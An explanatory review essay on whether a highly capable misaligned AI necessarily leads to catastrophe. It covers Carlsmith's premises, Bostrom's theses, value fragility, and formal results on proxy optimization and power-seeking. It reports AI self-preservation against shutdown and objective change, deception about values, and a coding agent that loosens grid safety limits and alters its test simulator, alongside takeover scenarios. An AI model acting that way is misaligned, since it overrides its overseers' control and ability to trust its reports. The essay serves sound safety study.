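# Does a misaligned but highly capable AI necessarily lead to catastrophe?

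## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of the worry rests on the inference that if an AI system is very capable and its goals differ from ours, catastrophe follows. In the usual picture, a capable system with the wrong goal takes control of people and resources because doing so helps it achieve that goal. The inference does not depend on the system being conscious or hating people.

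In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a small, vocal group that thinks extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI. Others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth studying in detail, and some doubt that the risk is worth even that much attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment prepared for governments, attributes the disagreement to uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities to undermine human control, and where people will deploy them.

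### Agents and capability

In this debate, an agent is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and picks the actions it expects to serve those goals. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent more practically, as a system that plans, works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

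The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has become the standard statement of the argument for catastrophe. It uses examples to show what counts as agency. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to winning. A thermostat and a ball rolling down a hill do not count.

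AlphaGo is still no threat to anyone, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith therefore adds two conditions. The first is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is strategic awareness, meaning that the system can judge about as well as a person how gaining or losing power would affect its plans. In the claim, "highly capable" means that an agent meets both conditions. This definition does not require placing humans and AI systems on a single scale of intelligence.

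### Misalignment comes in degrees

A misaligned system has goals that differ from those its designers or users intended. A system can also fail through incompetence, by pursuing the intended goals badly. If a bank builds a system to make money on the stock market and it loses money because it misjudged a share price, then on Carlsmith's account the system has failed but is not misaligned. He compares incompetence to an employee giving a poor presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

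A small flaw in an AI system's objectives is enough to make it misaligned. The philosopher David Thorstad observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a system would qualify if it set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Carlsmith gives a more everyday example, in which the designers of an AI system want it to supply electricity to towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system does not try to get more computing power or stop engineers from replacing it, and the future of humanity is not at stake.

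Thorstad quotes an example at the other end of the range, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because mass trials are the fastest way to find a cure.

The word "misaligned" describes both systems, so Thorstad proposes two stricter notions. Under "catastrophic underweighting", an agent considers human disempowerment far less bad than it should. Under "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that achievable progress on that goal outweighs the badness of disempowering everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that future systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but this does not establish that they will be misaligned in either of these ways.

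### Takeover, disempowerment and catastrophe

A takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive control of the world without human consent. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to shape their own future, whether or not they survive. A takeover always disempowers people, but disempowerment can also happen without one. For example, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive.

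An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the potential value of humanity's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, and notes that disempowered people might still live in material comfort. The distinction affects what an argument must prove, since showing that AI systems could take control does not show that everyone would die. Someone who expected those systems to create a splendid future might even deny that the outcome was a catastrophe.

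### Bostrom's two theses

The inference usually rests on two theses formulated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. For example, a system could be more intelligent than any human even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

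The thesis challenges the comforting idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice its goal was silly or cruel and drop it. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program built to lose. Making the program more intelligent gives it no reason to start trying to win or to relieve poverty. Bostrom can accept that there are moral truths, and even that fully grasping them would move an agent to act, because an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever else it needs to grasp them.

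Bales and colleagues report an objection from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would endanger humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes reflecting on one's own goals, and that such a machine would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues answer that people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. Their answer seems right, though limited. If tyrants can combine general intelligence with terrible aims, it is hard to see why a machine could not.

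Even if the orthogonality thesis is entirely true, it shows only that bad goals are possible. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligent system a particular goal. The thesis also allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare. Bostrom adds that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build, but this is a separate engineering claim that needs its own support.

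Intelligence and particular goals might also be strongly correlated in practice, even if every combination is possible in principle, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Developers choose training data, reward some behaviour and discard systems that behave badly, so the goals of the systems they build are not a random sample of all possible goals. Knowing that a combination is possible is therefore not enough to predict which goals a system will have.

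The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to narrow the possibilities. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even the pi machine has a reason to get more computers and avoid being switched off, since both would help it calculate more digits.

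The wording is cautious ("many", "likely", "a wide range"), but it moves from the claim that certain means would help an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims, and distinguishes both from the much stronger claim that the agent will pursue those means to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Whether artificial agents would have comparable scruples depends on their goals, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open. Researchers have tried to justify the steps between these claims with formal theorems about power.

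### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report turns the worry into an argument with six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. The labels are Thorstad's. By 2070:

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable, strategically aware agents.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
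4. Power-seeking: some deployed agents do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects. Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows into the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

To get an overall risk, one estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies:

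P(all six) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₃, for example, is the probability of the third premise given the first two. Suppose, for illustration, that the six probabilities are 80, 90, 50, 50, 50 and 90 percent. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, highly capable agents become possible in 800, and 720 of those also have the incentives. Alignment proves hard in 360 of these. Damaging power-seeking occurs in 180, it grows into full disempowerment in 90, and 81 end in existential catastrophe. The overall risk is therefore 8.1 percent, even though each premise is at least 50 percent likely given the earlier ones.

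Carlsmith reached about 5 percent this way in April 2021, and by May 2022 his estimate was above 10 percent. He warns against relying on such figures. His low and high guesses for the premises gave products from about 1 to about 40 percent. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and adding premises tends to lower the product. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

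The first three premises concern whether dangerous agents are feasible, wanted and hard to align. The step from there to catastrophe corresponds roughly to the last three, so the relevant number here is the probability of those three given the first three, rather than the total. In the invented example, 81 of the 360 futures that pass the third premise end in catastrophe, which is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith's own 2021 figures for the last three premises were 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 25 percent. That is much higher than his 5 percent total, but still far from certainty. Even someone who put 95 percent on each of the last three would end at about 86 percent.

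### Three readings of "necessarily"

People who say that a capable misaligned AI "necessarily" leads to catastrophe may mean any of at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against another.

On the universal reading, the claim covers every highly capable misaligned agent, so a single harmless one would refute it. An agent like the grid controller, but with strategic awareness, looks like a candidate, and Carlsmith accepts that one could exist. Training might instil habits of thought that avoid plans for gaining power while leaving other flaws in place. He expects this to be "a delicate dance", because the agent would have to keep passing over plans that served its goals and that it could easily recognise. The green-tea agent looks like an even clearer exception, but defenders of value fragility, the view that a future optimized very hard for values slightly different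 from ours is worth little by our own, would say it looks harmless only because nobody has imagined it with enough power. If they are right, even a mildly misaligned agent is no exception at the highest levels of capability.

On the default reading, which is weaker, catastrophe ordinarily follows unless someone takes effective steps to prevent it. Carlsmith words his version of instrumental convergence this way, as applying "in general and by default". Isolated exceptions do not refute such a claim. Whether it holds depends on which goals ordinary training tends to produce and how much work it takes to produce better ones.

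On the threshold reading, the inference holds only above some level of capability. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests that the classic argument tacitly assumed an AI system able to take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such a system would run little risk of failure and could avoid any route it had qualms about, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is harder, the argument also depends on the system's odds of success, how bad failure would be for it, and what it could achieve by behaving well.

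On this account, the threshold depends on the world around the agent. A system that could overpower today's institutions might face rival AI systems and far better computer security by the time anyone builds it. One can also combine the last two readings and hold that catastrophe is the default above the threshold and unlikely below it.

### If matching preferences make an agent harmless

People in this dispute often claim that a capable agent is harmless if its preferences match ours. This does not imply that an agent whose preferences do not match ours is harmful, although the two claims sound alike. Similarly, the fact that the street is wet when it rains does not imply that it is dry when it isn't raining, since someone may have washed it.

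The claim about matching preferences rules out capable agents whose preferences match ours but who do harm. All three readings of "necessarily" concern a different group, capable agents whose preferences don't match ours but who are harmless anyway. On the universal reading, there are no such agents. On the default reading, any such agents are rare or took special effort to build. On the threshold reading, there may be many at modest levels of capability but none at higher levels. The claim about matching preferences is compatible with all three readings, and equally with there being many such agents at every level of capability.

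A misaligned agent might not cause a catastrophe, for several reasons. Safeguards might prevent it from causing one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment with the developers' aims as sufficient for control but not necessary, since people may be able to control an unaligned system by other means. An agent might also have little to gain from power, or too much to lose by trying for it. Or it might be corrigible, meaning that it is willing to let its overseers correct it or shut it down, even if it doesn't share their values. Matching people's preferences is a far stricter condition than doing what one's designers intended, and many jobs don't call for it. Carlsmith points out that a house-cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's preferences in politics or romance.

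## Why a slightly wrong objective can do great harm when pursued very hard

The house-cleaning robot can ignore its owner's politics only because nothing it does affects politics. An agent powerful enough to reshape the world affects everything people care about, including whatever its designers forgot to mention. If value is fragile, even a small error in such an agent's values would destroy nearly everything people care about.

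The orthogonality thesis shows only that bad goals are possible. Value fragility would also make good goals hard to arrive at, because it implies that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are acceptable.

### Yudkowsky's claim and Carlsmith's version

The best-known statement of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that the future will be nearly worthless unless whatever steers it has inherited human morality reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it works out the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they reflect reality, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries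 but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this case is possible. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, but he adds that only some blows do this.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind need not get bored, because the human craving for novelty is an accident of evolution. He thinks most possible maximizers would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. To readers who would welcome a strange alien future, he answers that a taste for strangeness is itself a human value, and that nothing will act on it once the agents who hold it have lost control. He admits that the full defence of his claim rests on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, so the essay alone illustrates the claim more than it proves it.

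In Carlsmith's sharper version of the argument, a future optimized intensely for one value system will be low in value according to any other that differs even slightly. A slightly misaligned agent would therefore also think poorly of a future run by people. Anyone who accepts this argument should probably dread most other people's ideal futures too, since hardly any two people have exactly the same values.

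A lot depends on how intensely the AI pursues its objective, and Carlsmith asks how extreme the optimization has to be. Even a half-hearted attempt to fill the world with paperclips would leave little that people value, but that goal differs greatly from human values. A better test is an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In ordinary situations it would behave much as its designers intended. Carlsmith thinks similar values recommend similar actions over the usual range of options, so the optimization must be somewhat extreme before they diverge, but he leaves open how extreme.

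He also doubts that every superintelligent agent would optimize that hard. An agent might need only a small amount of resources to get 99 percent of the value it could ever achieve, or it might care only about the near future, or have values that partly concern its own conduct. So even if value fragility holds under extreme optimization, we may learn little from it about the systems people actually build.

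The mechanism is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives the example of a university department that counts publications. At first, pursuing a higher count improves the department's research. Later, its members publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

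### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks Yudkowsky's examples are the wrong kind because each one removes a value altogether (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022). A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But the faces that machine learning systems generate almost always have noses, and Grace guesses that the values they learn would likewise be slightly off, with nothing important missing. She also says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be a disaster. It is unclear whether it would be enough for an AI system to have a slightly different concept of justice, or to prefer satisfaction to joy a little more than it should.

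Her other main argument is that human values cover a region of possible values, since people would probably still disagree after long reflection. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, a future under its control would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by another person. Showing that alignment will be imperfect therefore doesn't show that catastrophe follows, because the system's values might still be close enough, and nobody knows how close they need to be. Someone who accepts the strongest form of Carlsmith's version can answer that a stranger's ideal future might be nearly worthless too. That answer is consistent, but it makes the worry much less specific to AI.

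Grace makes an exception for deceptive systems. If training accidentally produced an agent that only pretended to have the intended values, its real values could be almost anything, and the closeness of the training data would not prevent this.

Another weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. A commenter on Grace's earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, objected that any maximizer would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. Anh Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2015 that image-recognition networks will confidently classify images that people can't recognise at all. A model can be right about nearly every ordinary face and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face. Because a hard optimizer ends up in atypical cases, a model's accuracy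 on typical ones doesn't establish that its small errors are harmless, though Grace is right that the examples in *Value is Fragile* don't establish that such errors are fatal.

### What happens to the values an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to show how leaving something out of an objective leads to a loss. In the model, a person can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot optimizes a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes.

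They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits has fallen to its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective mentions, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and overall value is the sum of the four scores. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

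Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for an overall value of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention toward revenue and engagement, overall value climbs to its maximum of 20, with all four scores at 5. But the system's own score is still rising, so it continues until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Overall value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits something a person cares about eventually makes that person worse off without limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neth shows the importance of the last condition with an example in which someone cares about the total of happiness x and beauty y, where neither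 can be negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. The total drops from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although optimizing a proxy can obviously do harm on such a scale. Both objections seem right, and they show that an omission need not do great harm. They are less reassuring about existential catastrophe, because if an objective omits people's survival, the worst possible level is extinction.

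### Objectives that leave nothing out

An objective can include everything people care about and still trade those things off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. They prove that any combination of the two in which neither can be raised without lowering the other is the best outcome under some objective that values both. Under one such objective, the best outcome is to serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction.

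That result doesn't imply that a slight error in the rates has a large effect. Suppose people value two goods equally, and the squares of their amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is about 14.14. An agent that gives the first good 10 percent too much weight ends at about 7.4 and 6.7, for a total of 14.13, which is about 0.1 percent below the best. An agent that gives the second good no weight ends at 10 and 0, which lowers the total by nearly 30 percent. In this example, Grace's distinction between a small error and an omission holds even under perfect optimization. It need not hold everywhere, since Cross and colleagues find that the damage depends heavily on which combinations are possible.

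They also find a more troubling kind of error, in which an agent shares people's values in almost every possible situation but ranks the worst possible state of the world highest. However strictly researchers limit the share of situations in which the agent's values differ noticeably from people's, some continuous value function will meet the limit and still have this flaw. The proof copies people's values almost everywhere and adds a very narrow spike at the state people rate worst. In a small example, an agent controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the fourth, in which the trains collide, a perfect score. A weak optimizer might never find the spike, but a strong enough one would pursue it.

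Cross and colleagues say their proof shows that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they call the objective in the proof "not particularly natural". Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce. Assuming that simpler functions are more likely isn't enough, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace is largely about this unknown probability.

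### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to convey to make an objective safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A designer could instead score the agent's actions, for example by how closely they match what a person would do, but then the agent is less likely to discover anything people don't already know.

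In the model, the true reward, r*, scores every outcome from −1 to 1 according to the designer's preferences. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy reward, r̂, which is fixed in advance. The proxy might be handwritten code or a neural network fitted to people's choices between outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and, without making mistakes, chooses the policy (a complete plan of action) with the highest expected proxy reward.

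Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first, contemporary value, is the best average true reward a policy can get with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. In their example, a humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second, primordial value, is the best average true reward from fully optimizing a reward function chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They assume that primordial value is close to zero and that contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and count average performance below it as catastrophic.

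The paper's definition of catastrophe sets a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. The threshold can be as high as contemporary value, in which case any agent that does worse on average than a useless one counts as catastrophic. In the paper's example, which ends in a blackout, a utility company gives a coding agent an objective based on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

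Theorem 1 puts a minimum on the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(Bern(safety threshold) ‖ Bern(baseline term))

The left side is the mutual information between r* and r̂, measured in bits. The designer has to convey at least that many bits. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and the formula uses the most attainable outcome of all. The baseline term is the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation. Bern(a) is a coin that lands heads with probability a, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two such coins are:

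KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that every outcome is either safe or unsafe, that one in a hundred is safe, and that each is attainable with probability one in a million. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The designer had to fix the ranking without knowing which group would be attainable, so for the agent to end up safe half the time, about half of the million groups need a safe outcome at the top. A random ranking would put a safe outcome at the top of only one group in a hundred. Raising that share from 1 percent to 50 percent takes a certain number of bits per group, which the KL term gives. Because the rewards are independent,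 information about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer needs a million times that number of bits.

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the sum is:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer using only such choices would need more than two million of them. This would be expensive but feasible, and a model also learns a good deal about what people value from its training text.

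### What would make the bound prohibitive

With the threshold still at 0.5, the bound grows as follows:

| Attainability | Baseline term of 0.01 | Baseline term of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 291 kilobytes | 1.7 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 291 megabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.7 terabytes |

The baseline term has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm. Making it ten million times smaller makes the bound only six times larger. Attainability has a far greater effect, since making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain makes the bound a thousand times larger.

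Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for their coding agent. In their example, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, including prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes, so the whole plan would require an impossible amount of information.

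The terabyte figure is hard to justify because it measures the length of a full description of one outcome, whereas the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its full description. For the KL term to run to terabytes, the baseline term would have to be smaller than one divided by 2 to the power of several trillion. Nobody could be that sure that an agent with a random objective would leave nothing of value. If there were even a one in a billion chance that it would produce a perfect outcome, with no value otherwise, the KL term would be at most 14 bits.

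As the table shows, millions or billions of contingencies are therefore not enough by themselves. But the attainability of an exact record could be far lower than one in a billion. A year of logs contains many details that the agent can't control, and if a hundred of them were equivalent to coin flips, attainability would be below one in 10³⁰. The bound would then be prohibitive whatever the baseline term. So the conclusion can still hold, but only if people's preferences about one exact record give no information about their preferences about another.

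### Whether the assumptions hold

Theorem 1 assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one record is good gives no information about another that differs only in a single timestamp. Real preferences don't work this way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, the agent knows which outcomes belong together, and rewards are independent only between cells. The formula is the same but uses the attainability of the most attainable cell. If a cell is much easier to attain than any single outcome in it, the bound shrinks.

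Marklund and colleagues expect it to stay large because they think similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an agent can attain either every outcome in a cell or none of them, so the cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome in it.

This seems wrong for the cells that matter most. Suppose the grid's records differ in 20 yes-or-no facts that the agent can't control and nobody cares about, such as whether it rains on a given day. Then there are about a million versions of a year in which the grid runs well and people stay in charge of it. If the facts behave like coin flips, each version is attainable in about one environment in a million, but a competent agent can attain some version in every environment. The cell as a whole therefore has an attainability of one, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

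When the lower bound is small, the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect failure, but the true requirement could still be enormous. Whether a few bits are enough depends on two things the theorem doesn't address: how finely one has to divide outcomes before everything in a cell is equally good, and how reliably an agent can reach at least one good cell.

The model also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is, and that the designer can't tailor the proxy to the environment the agent will face. But a real utility company knows its own grid, and that knowledge narrows the range of possible environments, which raises attainability and lowers the bound.

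Finally, the agent in Theorem 1 optimizes a fixed objective completely and with full knowledge of its environment. Marklund and colleagues write in the abstract that the results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce, but an objective is not the same thing as the trained system. They note in the conclusion that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system without further learning, so it isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were, but Marklund and colleagues leave open when that would happen.

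### Optimizing less and continuing to learn

The same paper shows that an objective too crude for full optimization can still be useful. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that balances proxy reward against staying close to a harmless starting point. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize:

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

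Here P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimization pressure. Suppose there are two such policies and the proxy scores one of them one point higher. With λ at 0, the agent picks each policy half the time. With λ at 1, it picks the higher-scoring policy 73 percent of the time, and with λ at 10, it almost always does.

The theorem assumes only that some of the uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Then, for any information budget above zero, some proxy within that budget and some positive level of pressure let the agent do better on average than contemporary value. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly random noise with a small amount of the true reward mixed in. Light pressure toward this proxy helps on average because the noise favours no particular policy.

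So a misaligned agent can be useful if it doesn't optimize too hard, which counts against the claim that a misaligned, highly capable AI always leads to catastrophe. The theorem doesn't specify how hard is too hard, though, and the guaranteed improvement may be very small. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization starts to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Engineers can sometimes find that point by increasing optimization gradually and watching the results, but this is safe only if they can undo the damage when they go too far. In practice, developers limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Other researchers have proposed agents designed to optimize only mildly.

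Limiting optimization also limits what an agent can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep learning people's preferences while in use. The designer could give feedback on its actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and gather evidence from its surroundings. The designer would then not have to plan for every contingency in advance. For example, the utility company could object when the agent first loosened a safety limit, even if the company had not foreseen this. The paper does not prove when this approach would prevent catastrophe.

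Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, the robot keeps improving the world if a person regularly updates the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. The improvement continues until those attributes no longer matter more than the ones left out. The proof requires that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. If the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant between updates, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

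Grace reaches a similar view without a formal model. In her earlier post, she argues that if AI systems gain influence gradually, the danger depends on how fast people can correct the systems' values compared with how fast that influence grows. Some companies and political movements already have aims that don't match most people's values, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them, though far from perfectly. She isn't convinced that slightly misaligned AI systems would be worse. A sudden takeover would be different, because it could lock in the AI's errors before anyone could correct them.

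All of these proposals rely on people being able to change the agent's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the agent must not interfere with such changes, and their model assumes that it doesn't. A capable agent that cared only about its current objective would have a reason to interfere, since it would expect to achieve less of that objective after the change.

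## Whether agents with most goals would seek power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One is to protect their objectives from change, though he allows for a few exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals. Several others, such as self-protection and acquiring resources, also appear on Bostrom's list. Because of these drives, a system with a harmless goal could still cause harm.

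Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most alarming version of this case in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare goals to destinations. Drivers are going to many different places, but almost all have to stop for fuel. They imagine a superintelligence with perhaps millions of strange goals, none of which is best served by people being alive and free. It has no wish to hurt anyone, but they argue that its indifference to people would be enough to make it dangerous. It would want to survive, run on better computers and claim as many resources as it could. It would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might destroy it or force it to share those resources.

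They write "almost any goal" because they accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people. The fuel comparison is also less worrying than their conclusion, since drivers who need fuel buy it without trying to take over the supply. Concluding that an AI would seek to take over requires showing how strongly, and how often, an agent's goals would favour more power.

### A theorem about keeping options open

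Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show mathematically that agents with most goals would seek power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states, choosing an action in each and collecting a reward that depends on the state. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and an optimal policy is one that collects as much reward as possible under that weighting.

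They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much power a state gives, one works out how well an optimal agent could do from there under each of many reward functions, and takes the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

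Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

Nobody knows which reward function a future agent will have, so "most" needs a definition that doesn't rely on a guess. Turner and colleagues start with a reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that most reward functions favour one option over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first option as favour the second.

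Their main theorem concerns a perfectly patient agent, which maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so only where it ends up matters. If one set of final destinations contains a relabelled copy of another set, then under most reward functions the agent does better by ending up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single destination with no way out, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding shutdown whenever it could end up elsewhere.

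In a simple example, an agent chooses between a branch that leads to shutdown and one that leads to a corridor with three rooms, where it will stay forever in whichever room it enters. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other 18. A patient agent therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the orders. The probability that it avoids shutdown is also three-quarters if the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, because each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

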